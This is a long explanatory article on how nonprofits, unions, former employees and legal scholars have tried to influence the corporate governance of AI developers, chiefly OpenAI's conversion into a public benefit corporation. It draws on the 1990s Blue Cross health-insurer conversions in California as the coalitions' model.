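# Civil society coalitions and the corporate governance of AI developers

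## Who controls an AI company, and where outsiders can press

A civil society coalition is a group of independent organisations or people, outside government and business, who act together on an agreed demand. Since 2024, coalitions of nonprofits, foundations, unions, former employees and legal scholars have tried to influence the corporate governance of AI developers, meaning the rules and bodies that determine who controls a company, whose interests its directors must serve and who can enforce that duty. Their largest dispute is over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation on October 28, 2025. Other coalitions have acted as shareholders in listed companies or campaigned to make developers publish more about their safety work.

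Consultation means that a company asks outsiders for their views but keeps the decision to itself. Disclosure means that it gives them the documents, figures or terms they need to judge that decision. A company can consult outsiders extensively while disclosing almost nothing, and these coalitions have spent much of their history testing how much outsiders can change in that position.

### Boards, duties and charitable assets

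A corporation's board of directors has the final say over it. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves big transactions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit instead of their own. Who must benefit depends on the kind of corporation, and much of the fight over OpenAI is about this question.

In an ordinary business corporation, the directors answer to shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it cannot pay out profits to owners, and its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents. The law permanently commits a charity's property, called charitable assets, to charitable purposes. The attorney general, a state's chief law officer, oversees charities on the public's behalf.

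*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, cites a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*. Under its rule, the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. The letter also cites California decisions in which the courts asked only whether a new use of charitable money fitted the purpose for which the charity held the money, not whether the new use was desirable. On this reading, directors of a charity that exists to make AI go well cannot decide to fund clinics instead, however good the clinics are.

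A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public benefit. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the Delaware rule that directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't rank these three, so a PBC's directors may decide that profit outweighs the mission, whereas a charity's directors must put the mission first. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, noted in May 2025 that a PBC's management also decides how to pursue the benefit and how to measure success.

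Enforcement is weak too. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for getting the balance wrong, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Hedley and colleagues object that this leaves enforcement to the people with the strongest financial reasons to favor returns. That seems right about typical investors, but a few foundations could buy $2 million of stock in a listed PBC and sue. Even then, the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and minimally sensible.

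### OpenAI from 2015 to 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, largely because they worried that Google would develop the most powerful AI first. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Building AGI is only one way to serve that purpose. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project comes close to AGI first.

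Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, by Hedley and colleagues' count, which is very little for a company that wants to train frontier models. So in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and offer them to staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed an agreement under which, as Frazier quotes it, the duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit, and its contract with Microsoft, the key investor, gave Microsoft no right to AGI technology.

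OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. An investor would keep returns up to the cap, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. ProMarket gives the ceiling as 100 times the investment, which OpenAI announced in 2019 for its first round of investors while expecting lower multiples in later rounds. Under that cap, a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the last $500 million would go to the nonprofit. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect about $10 billion before the cap reduced their returns.

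The profit cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI planned for that outcome, and in 2019 it expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. In 2021 Altman gave another reason for the cap, saying that an incentive to maximise profit indefinitely was dangerous in a company building very powerful systems. The nonprofit therefore owned any value above the cap. Such a claim is hard to value, and a charity could easily sell it for too little.

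OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to control the company. In November 2023 it used that power to remove Sam Altman as CEO, saying he had not communicated adequately with the directors. Employees threatened to resign en masse, investors also pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board's legal power was limited in practice because employees could quit and take the company's value with them.

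In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. But under the arrangement it reached with the two states in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors of the new OpenAI Group PBC.

### How the other developers differ

| Developer | Legal form in late 2026 | Who chooses the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, not listed | The nonprofit |
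| Anthropic | PBC, listed in November 2026 | A trust fills four of seven seats; the founders' share decides the other three |
| Google (Alphabet) | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have roughly half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders, with one vote per share and no controlling owner |
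| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Elon Musk |

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has the most elaborate arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, describes the two that matter most. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds one class, which lets it elect a majority of the board. The other is a single share for the seven co-founders, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic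 After the IPO*, but their shares carry no general vote.

The sitting trustees choose who serves as a trustee, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put growing pressure on this structure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can also refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the matter to a vote of employees. The trust's majority on the seven-seat board depends on this seat, because the trust fills three of the others and the founders' share determines the remaining three.

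xAI is simpler. It merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, whose holders elect a majority of the board, and warns investors that Musk will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes. There is no trust or nonprofit above him.

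### Standing, and why so much runs through two attorneys general

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A plaintiff normally needs an injury of their own or some legal relationship to the thing in dispute. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to benefit humanity, so no individual has a better claim than anyone else. If anyone could sue, a charity could face many lawsuits from people who disagree about what its purpose requires, so American law mostly leaves enforcement to the attorney general. There are exceptions for a charity's own directors and for people with a special interest in the matter, and California's attorney general can authorise a private party to sue in the state's name, but a concerned citizen or an advocacy group usually won't qualify under any of these.

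When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, experts doubted that he had standing, even though he had co-founded it and given it money. They also thought its founding commitments were legally vague, though ProMarket added that they did not necessarily think he was wrong. He had lost the case by June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026).

Outsiders are left with persuading state attorneys general to act. For OpenAI, the relevant ones are in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and charitable assets. Either can investigate, demand documents, negotiate conditions, and ask a court to stop a transaction or remove directors. Anyone may write to them, but nobody outside government can make them act or share what they learn from an investigation. A company can therefore disclose a great deal to the state while the coalition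 that prompted the inquiry sees none of it.

Frazier thinks this is a poor way to govern such a company. He argues that state attorneys general lack the resources and political will, and that differing state rules leave developers room to gamble on strained readings of the law. He wants Congress to create a federal charter for frontier developers. The worry about resources is serious, but for a coalition with little money, having to convince two offices instead of a whole legislature is a considerable advantage. That advantage comes from OpenAI's history as a charity. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX hold no comparable charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, so coalitions have to find another way to influence them.

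### The other pressure points

Anyone with standing can sue, and a court can order a company to stop an activity, pay money or hand over evidence. People without standing can ask to file a friend-of-the-court brief, which the judge can ignore. Lawsuits also help people who aren't involved in them, because filings are usually public. Hedley and colleagues took Altman's 2015 email proposing a nonprofit "Manhattan Project for AI" from an exhibit in Musk's suit, and some of OpenAI's fullest explanations for the restructuring from its pleadings in the same case. The coalition got this material through other people's litigation rather than through consultation.

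Legislatures can impose the same duties on every developer in their jurisdiction, which no lawsuit can do. Anyone may lobby them, including the developers. Legislatures can also call witnesses. In May 2023 Altman listed OpenAI's safeguards for a Senate subcommittee, including nonprofit control and the profit caps, and said that the structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. Two years later, the open letter's signatories used that testimony to ask what had changed.

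Securities regulators get involved when a company wants to raise money from the public. The SEC can require the company to describe its ownership, governance and risks, and misleading statements can bring liability. It does not judge whether the governance arrangement is a good one. When loops (2026) published *Anthropic's corporate structure* pseudonymously on the forum LessWrong on October 7, 2026, Anthropic's trust agreement was not public, so loops had to guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed a prospectus with a chapter on its governance and the associated risks. OpenAI had also filed for a listing in June 2026, but confidentially, which lets the SEC read a draft that the public cannot. Altman then ruled out going public that year, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, so such disclosure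 is still some way off at the company where coalitions have asked for it most.

Shareholders with voting stock can elect directors and vote on proposals, most of which are advisory even when they pass. Meta and SpaceX each have one shareholder who can outvote all the others combined. At Anthropic, the public's shares carry 49.9 percent of the vote for three board seats, so public shareholders can't win any of them if the founders vote together. Microsoft is the developer where a coalition of investors could win a vote.

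Staff have no legal power over the board in most companies, yet in November 2023 OpenAI's employees brought back, within days, a chief executive whom the nonprofit's board had removed. No outside group has matched that influence. Many of the employees held stakes in the company, however, so staff can't be counted on to defend the mission. Former staff can help outsiders in a different way, by sharing what they know about the company. OpenAI recognized this and pressed departing employees into highly restrictive non-disparagement agreements, a practice that became public in May 2024.

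Public opinion can't force a company to change by itself. A company that is growing fast can tolerate losing many customers and getting a lot of bad press. Public opinion influences elected officials most, and these include the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

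## The health-care conversions of the 1990s that supplied the method

Consumer advocates in California learned how to press a state regulator over a charity's assets decades before OpenAI's restructuring. In the 1980s and 1990s, many American nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies, a change known as a conversion. The advocates argued that the public should get the full value of each converted nonprofit.

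One of them, Judith Bell, co-directed the West Coast office of Consumers Union, the consumer group now called Consumer Reports, and later joined the campaign over OpenAI as an executive of the San Francisco Foundation. Much of what follows comes from her 1996 article in The American Prospect, which is detailed but partisan.

### Why nonprofits converted, and who got rich

Most health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which combine insurance with a network of doctors and hospitals, began as nonprofits. Federal law gave start-up grants only to nonprofit HMOs, and states at first banned for-profit ones. By the mid-1980s every state except Minnesota had lifted its ban. For-profit companies' share of California's HMO market rose from 16 percent in 1980 to 65 percent in 1994. The shift to for-profit ownership came later and faster among hospitals. In 1993, 18 nonprofit hospitals merged with or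 sold themselves to for-profit businesses, and 176 did so in 1994.

The converting nonprofits argued that they needed capital. A nonprofit can borrow and save, but it can't sell shares. Blue Cross plans, the nonprofit insurers that doctors and hospitals had set up in the 1930s, had also originally charged everyone in an area the same premium, so commercial insurers could lure away the healthy customers with lower rates. Bell didn't believe in the capital shortage, since most analysts thought hospitals had built too much already. She thought the executives' own gains better explained the conversions.

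Those gains came from a low valuation. The nonprofit and its regulator would agree on a price far below what the business was worth, and charity would receive only that amount. Executives would buy shares in the new company just as cheaply, and the shares would rise to their market value when it went public. Regulators valued the HMO PacifiCare at $360,000 when it converted in 1984. Less than a year later the market valued it at $45 million, 125 times as much. Growth surely can't explain an increase that large. Some regulators had counted only tangible property, although most of an HMO's value is in its name, contracts and subscriber list.

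Consumers Union's first big success was HealthNet, an HMO with nearly 900,000 members that in 1991 put its own value at $104 million. Consumers Union demanded public scrutiny, the California Department of Corporations rejected the figure, and competitors started bidding. HealthNet turned down every bid but had to raise its payment to $300 million in cash plus 80 percent of the new company's stock. The foundation that received the payment was worth $800 million to $900 million by 1996. Thirty-three HealthNet executives bought the other 20 percent of the stock for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 those shares were worth about $315 million.

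### Blue Cross of California, 1992 to 1996

Blue Cross of California had been a nonprofit insurer since 1937. In August 1992 it asked the Department of Corporations to let it move its most profitable operations into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sell some of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross would remain a nonprofit and keep 80 percent of the shares. It called this a "restructuring" and argued that it owed charity nothing, because the law applied only when an entire nonprofit became a for-profit business. Consumers Union objected, but the department approved the plan.

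In January 1993 WellPoint's share sale raised $517 million for Blue Cross and gave critics a market value to cite. According to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history, a lawyer for the state legislature pointed out that the stock market valued WellPoint at $2.6 billion. Legislators introduced a bill to make Blue Cross pay hundreds of millions of dollars, then dropped it in exchange for a much smaller commitment. The company history describes that commitment as a $100 million lump sum plus $5 million a year, but the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994) and Bell's account both describe it as $100 million spread over 20 years. At a 7 percent discount rate, $5 million a year for 20 years is worth about $53 million up front, which is 2 percent of $2.6 billion.

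Gary Mendoza became commissioner of corporations in August 1993 and reopened the question. He treated the public as a shareholder and told Blue Cross's directors that no shareholder would accept such a return. In April 1994 he asked for at least $100 million that year and at least 40 percent of Blue Cross's WellPoint stock for a new foundation. Blue Cross offered 12 million shares, worth $363 million, and $25 million in cash on top of the old commitment. The newspaper described the shares as 22.5 percent of Blue Cross's stake, but 12 million of 80 million shares is 15 percent.

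Harry Snyder, Bell's co-director, said that Mendoza's steps were "not nearly enough" and that Blue Cross had no right to keep the money. On that view, all of it belonged to charity and there was no percentage to negotiate. Consumers Union and its allies made this case in protest letters, administrative petitions and legal analyses, and the state's medical association, nurses' association and service employees' union joined them. Mendoza threatened enforcement action. In mid-1994, the national Blue Cross association removed another obstacle by changing its rules to let a for-profit company hold the main license to the Blue Cross name.

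In September 1994 Blue Cross gave in on the amount and offered to put all its assets, mainly WellPoint shares worth $2.2 billion, into a new foundation. But Blue Cross's own 19 directors would run the foundation, with its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, as chairman, the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (1994) reported. Schaeffer also sat on WellPoint's board. The foundation's proposed tax status would have let it contribute to election campaigns and sponsor ballot initiatives. Consumers Union warned that it could become a lobbying and research arm of the company. Directors loyal to WellPoint might also refuse to sell its stock when a charity ought to, or vote the shares to protect its managers.

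The two sides also disagreed about how to set the price. Blue Cross wanted to use WellPoint's share price, and Mendoza wanted outside bids. In March 1995 a competitor, Blue Shield of California, offered $4.5 billion for WellPoint and then $4.8 billion. The company had been worth less than $2.8 billion at the previous September's share price, which supported Mendoza's case for outside bids. WellPoint refused both offers and agreed to merge with HealthNet's parent company. Mendoza approved that deal on condition that the new foundations stayed out of politics and loosened their ties to WellPoint. The merger then collapsed, leaving the creation of the foundations uncertain for a few months.

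WellPoint and Blue Cross filed their last plan in February 1996 and completed it on May 20. WellPoint paid its shareholders $10 a share in cash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Blue Cross held 80 million shares, so its portion came to $800 million. WellPoint also paid for the rest of Blue Cross's commercial business. The state required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) puts the final total for charity at over $3.2 billion in cash and stock.

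The advocates won on value but had to compromise on the independence of the two foundations that received the assets. The California Endowment is an ordinary charitable foundation, and most of its first directors were new and independent. Three search firms helped choose them under the commissioner's supervision. Robert Ross, who later led the Endowment, served on OpenAI's advisory commission in 2025. The California HealthCare Foundation has the looser tax status that Blue Cross had wanted, and former Blue Cross directors held most of its seats. Its charter banned political activity and lobbying and imposed the stricter conflict-of-interest rules of an ordinary charity, and it could not drop these protections without the attorney general's approval. The Endowment started with $900 million and the Foundation with $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, although Bell expected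 the Endowment to end up with more than $2 billion. The two foundations had five years to cut their voting share in WellPoint below 5 percent.

The advocates were only partly responsible for this outcome. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* gives much of the credit to WellPoint's political mistakes, which included insulting an important legislator and annoying the governor. The change of commissioner also mattered a great deal. The advocates had made their case to the same department in 1992 and got nothing. They needed an official who was willing to act, and they had their arguments ready when the new commissioner took over.

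### The rule, and how often it held

Bell's rule, drawn from the California cases, was that a converting nonprofit should transfer 100 percent of its fair market value to a charitable foundation whose board consists entirely of new, independent members. She also wanted public notice, hearings, and fees from the company to pay for the regulator's experts. The rule rests on *cy pres*, an old legal doctrine that requires a charity's assets to go to a purpose as close as possible to the original one when the charity can't continue in its original form. Payment in stock also became part of the method, because it gives the foundation a share of later growth. WellPoint's stock price tripled within a few years of the conversion.

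Results elsewhere were uneven. Nevada's regulators did not value the state's Blue Cross plan before letting it merge into Colorado's, according to Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013), and when the merged company converted, Colorado got $155 million and Nevada $1.5 million. In New York, legislators voted in January 2002 to spend 95 percent of the proceeds from Empire Blue Cross on raises for hospital workers. Consumers Union won standing to challenge that law but lost in the state's highest court. Georgia passed a law that let its Blue Cross plan convert without paying anything to charity. Community groups sued and settled for about $80 million, according to Consumer Reports (2013).

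Bell has estimated that advocacy of this kind preserved $15 billion for charity, of which Blue Cross of California would account for about a fifth. Because Bell led the work, the estimate is not independent, and it is hard to check because nobody knows what regulators would have demanded without pressure. But the figure is plausible. In *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*, Phillip Isenberg, who had negotiated with Blue Cross as a California legislator, counted 81 conversion foundations with a total of $9.3 billion at the end of 1996, and many conversions were still to come.

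### What the public was entitled to see

At first, state regulators gave the public little access to their reviews of conversions. New York's insurance commissioner refused to release records on two new for-profit subsidiaries of Empire Blue Cross until after approving them. Maryland's commissioner didn't plan to hold hearings on a Blue Cross conversion until a newspaper drew attention to it. States then began to pass conversion laws. Isenberg cited a 1998 review of 14 states with hospital conversion laws, 12 of which required a public hearing.

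California passed a law for health plans in 1995 and a more detailed one for hospitals in 1996. Under the hospital law, as shown in the California Attorney General's copy of the *Corporations Code*, a nonprofit that runs a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets or control to a for-profit company. The attorney general must hold at least one public meeting, with at least 14 days' notice, and make the filing public. One factor the attorney general considers is whether the price is what the assets would most likely bring in a competitive and open market. The attorney general can hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense.

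People who attend a public hearing may still lack the figures. More than 1,200 Kansans went to meetings about the sale of their state's Blue Cross plan, and one of their complaints was the lack of objective information. Washington State gave outsiders more access in 2003, when Premera Blue Cross wanted to convert. Its insurance commissioner admitted more than two dozen individuals and groups as interveners, with the right to demand documents from Premera, call their own experts and cross-examine the company's witnesses. Outsiders rarely get that much access, and they had it in this case because the commissioner chose to grant it. He rejected the conversion the next year.

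California's hospital law doesn't cover OpenAI, which runs no health facilities. Other California charities face a much lighter requirement. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*, they must give the attorney general written notice 20 days before they dispose of all or substantially all of their assets, but the section doesn't require consent or a hearing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Regulations Under Nonprofit Corporation Law* (2013) places these notices in a public file but lets the attorney general withhold trade secrets and other confidential documents. For an AI company, that exception could cover most of what an outsider would want to read.

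Even the notice rule has been disputed. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which applied the Blue Cross method to OpenAI, argues that the rule required OpenAI to report its 2019 transfer of staff and technology to its for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) maintains that OpenAI did report the change to the attorney general's office, citing an annual registration form from November 2020. That form was filed more than a year after the transfer, so it is a poor substitute for the 20 days' advance notice the rule requires.

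### Objections to the foundations and to the analogy

WellPoint's general counsel thought that charity had simply benefited from the company's good performance. This view has some merit, since Blue Cross ran a $55 million deficit in 1986 and its managers turned it around. But they were managing a charity's property, and a hired manager who makes a business more valuable doesn't become its owner.

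The new foundations attracted critics, and their money, which had no living donor, tempted politicians. In New Mexico, the regulator who oversaw a conversion appointed himself to the resulting foundation's board and became its chairman. Yates and David, who worked at the foundation endowed by HealthNet's conversion, disliked the label "conversion foundation" because they thought it encouraged the state to treat the money as its own. They recalled a California bill that would have moved all such foundations' assets into one large public foundation. The bill passed the Assembly but died in the Senate.

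The method is harder to apply to OpenAI. Blue Cross still owned 80 percent of WellPoint, and the stock market priced WellPoint every day. OpenAI had no listed shares, and by 2025 investors and employees held large claims on the business. Its nonprofit came out of the restructuring with about 26 percent, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. OpenAI also argues that the nonprofit already received fair value in 2019, when it got a capped stake in the subsidiary that matched an independent valuation of what it transferred. If so, the remaining question is what all the nonprofit's interests were worth by 2025. Besides the capped stake, it held a separate claim to the profits above the caps. Capitol Weekly's *Public needs more details on OpenAI restructure proposal* points out that the nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI itself, a role unlike anything the insurers'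 foundations had to value.

Money could also replace most of what a nonprofit insurer did. The Milbank Quarterly's *In This Issue* reports that Hall and Conover found little sign that Blue Cross conversions had made health care less affordable or accessible, although doctors and hospitals had to accept deep discounts. If a for-profit Blue Cross serves its members about as well as the old one, giving up control of the company in return for $3 billion for clinics is an excellent deal for the public. But OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and grants to good causes may do little toward that. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* raises this worry about OpenAI's plans for a charity focused on health care, education and science. The Blue Cross foundations had to give up nearly all their votes in WellPoint within five years. The same requirement at OpenAI would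 make the charity independent of the company, but only by ending its control over how the company builds AGI.

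## How the coalitions around OpenAI formed, January 2024 to April 2025

The campaigns over OpenAI grew out of the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. After a charity's board dismissed the chief executive of a company worth $86 billion, investors reportedly began demanding an end to nonprofit control, according to *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* (2025), an article in the AI industry newsletter *Obsolete*. Critics noticed how fast the board had lost. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and billions of dollars in employee stock sales depended on his return.

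### Public Citizen's five letters

On January 9, 2024, Robert Weissman, president of the national consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status. This was almost a year before OpenAI announced the restructuring. Weissman explained in Public Citizen's *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status* that he thought for-profit interests had won in November 2023. He argued that if the company now controlled the charity, California law required Bonta to seek the charity's dissolution and move the value of its assets to other charities with similar purposes. He suggested new foundations for AI ethics and safety, and cited Blue Cross of California as the precedent.

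Weissman had no inside documents, so he based his later letters on news reports and other people's lawsuits. In March, his *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* cited an Axios report that Altman alone owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund in which OpenAI had invested nothing. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary, but it had lasted more than a year.

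He also borrowed an argument from the complaint that Elon Musk had just filed against OpenAI. The nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's license did not cover, so a board that sided with investors could protect Microsoft's access by never declaring that OpenAI had reached it. In June, Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* added that OpenAI's safety leaders had left and that the company had replaced their team with a group under Altman.

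By September 2024 the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to remove nonprofit control. Weissman responded in Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* by estimating the value of the nonprofit's interest in the company. The nonprofit's share wasn't public, so he started from its power to control the company. He said buyers usually pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent for control of a business. Investors were valuing OpenAI at $150 billion, so 20 percent came to $30 billion. He treated this as a minimum because it left out the nonprofit's claim to returns above the profit caps, which the new investors wanted to abolish. The estimate is crude, since ordinary takeovers are a poor guide to a company whose owner had to put a mission ahead of profit, but nobody outside OpenAI had the figures to make a much better one.

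Weissman's most unusual demand was about AGI. OpenAI would pay for an independent expert board, which would define AGI, receive reports from the company twice a year and publish short summaries. If the board decided that OpenAI had built AGI, the company would hand the technology to the State of California, or at least license it to the state and federal governments for free. It is hard to picture a state government running a frontier model, and Weissman himself called the idea unorthodox. The reporting requirement was more practical, and would have let the public follow how close OpenAI was to building the technology its charity existed to govern.

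Public Citizen sent its fifth letter of the year in December, according to its *OpenAI's Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*. That month Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin, to whom Weissman had also addressed his March letter, wrote to OpenAI. He reminded the company that its articles of incorporation irrevocably dedicated its assets to its charitable purpose, KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports. Public Citizen may deserve some credit for this, but OpenAI's plans were so widely known by then that the attorney general's office would probably have looked into them anyway.

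### EyesOnOpenAI

The broadest coalition came out of California's nonprofit sector. In October 2024 Orson Aguilar, who runs LatinoProsperity, which works to close the Latino wealth gap, called Fred Blackwell, the chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, and his colleague Judith Bell, who had fought the health-care conversions of the 1990s. The group commissioned a legal memo, and on January 29, 2025 it sent Attorney General Bonta a letter signed by the leaders of 27 organisations. The letter seems to have been written in a hurry, since San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) has the wrong year on its first page and a footnote that ends with the placeholder "CITE".

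About a dozen of the signatories ran foundations or other grantmakers, including the James Irvine Foundation and the Omidyar Network. Two of these grantmakers, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, were created through the conversions of Blue Cross and HealthNet. The other signatories came from groups such as the Asian Law Caucus, the faith-based organising network PICO California, and TechEquity, and no AI safety organisation signed.

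They asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's past conduct and its plans, and to block the restructuring until an independent valuation and a governing body free of profit-seeking incentives were in place to protect the charitable assets. They also asked for a meeting.

A shared interest in charity law united these organisations. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), Aguilar warned of a precedent that could damage nonprofits in general. He later told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), that he worried founders would use nonprofit status to attract talent and trust, then cash out once the organisation became valuable. A foundation executive with no opinion about AGI has good reason to share that worry, because foundations depend on public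 trust in charities.

More than 50 organisations had joined the coalition by April 9, 2025, when it filed a petition with Bonta. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) put the number at about 60 and noted that a formal petition would require his office to respond. The new members included the California Teamsters' public affairs council, the food and commercial workers' union for the western states, and the United Domestic Workers.

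The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* summarised the petition's two demands, which were that Bonta calculate the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and that he make OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits. Neither demand concerned jobs or working conditions, so the unions probably contributed more political influence than new arguments. Bonta is an elected Democrat, and unions matter a great deal to Democrats in California.

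The coalition cited $157 billion in charitable assets in January and up to $300 billion in April. Both figures were valuations of the entire company, so they overstated what belonged to charity. Over seven months, outsiders' figures for the nonprofit's interests ranged from $30 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI could have narrowed that range at any time by publishing the nonprofit's share and the terms of the profit caps.

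### Not For Private Gain

Former OpenAI employees complained that the company had recruited them partly by promising that a nonprofit would control what they built. On April 11, 2025, twelve of them asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk's challenge to the restructuring. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. Obsolete reported that one of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff.

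Six days later another group, whose members overlapped with the twelve, wrote to both attorneys general. According to Obsolete, the main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of the AI policy nonprofit Encode; and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They published the letter on April 23 as Not For Private Gain, the name the group has used since. Hedley told the Associated Press that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created" (*Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*).

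More than 30 people and organisations signed. Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, although some news reports implied that all 30 had. Three were Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Hart's signature is especially relevant because he won his prize for work on contracts, including who should have control in situations the contract doesn't cover.

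The signatories had different reasons for concern. Nisan Stiennon, a former employee, wrote that OpenAI might one day build technology that "could get us all killed". Other signatories came from AI ethics research, a Catholic social justice lobby and a children's advocacy institute.

Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) asked the attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. Investors' profits would stay capped, and any AGI would belong to the nonprofit. The signatories recognised that this would achieve little if the board remained weak, so they also asked the states to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure, and to ensure that most of the remaining directors had no financial interest in the company. The board would get its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management.

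They listed 13 questions for the states to investigate, covering which alternatives the board had considered, whether any director would receive shares, and whether the board had approved investments that depended on the restructuring. OpenAI had not answered the questions publicly.

### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and AB 501

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), a new organisation under Jeffrey Mark Gardner, tried to change the law instead. It sponsored AB 501, a California bill authored by the Democratic assemblymember Diane Papan. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it.

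CANI's spokesperson called it a grassroots organisation. According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), she named Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024, among its funders.

Papan introduced the bill in February 2025 and filed the text aimed at conversions on March 24. The text did not mention OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), it applied to startup nonprofits with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. Such a nonprofit would have been barred from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total, or from becoming a business corporation or a public benefit corporation. The rule would have bound OpenAI whatever the attorney general decided, and would have removed his ability to bargain over conditions.

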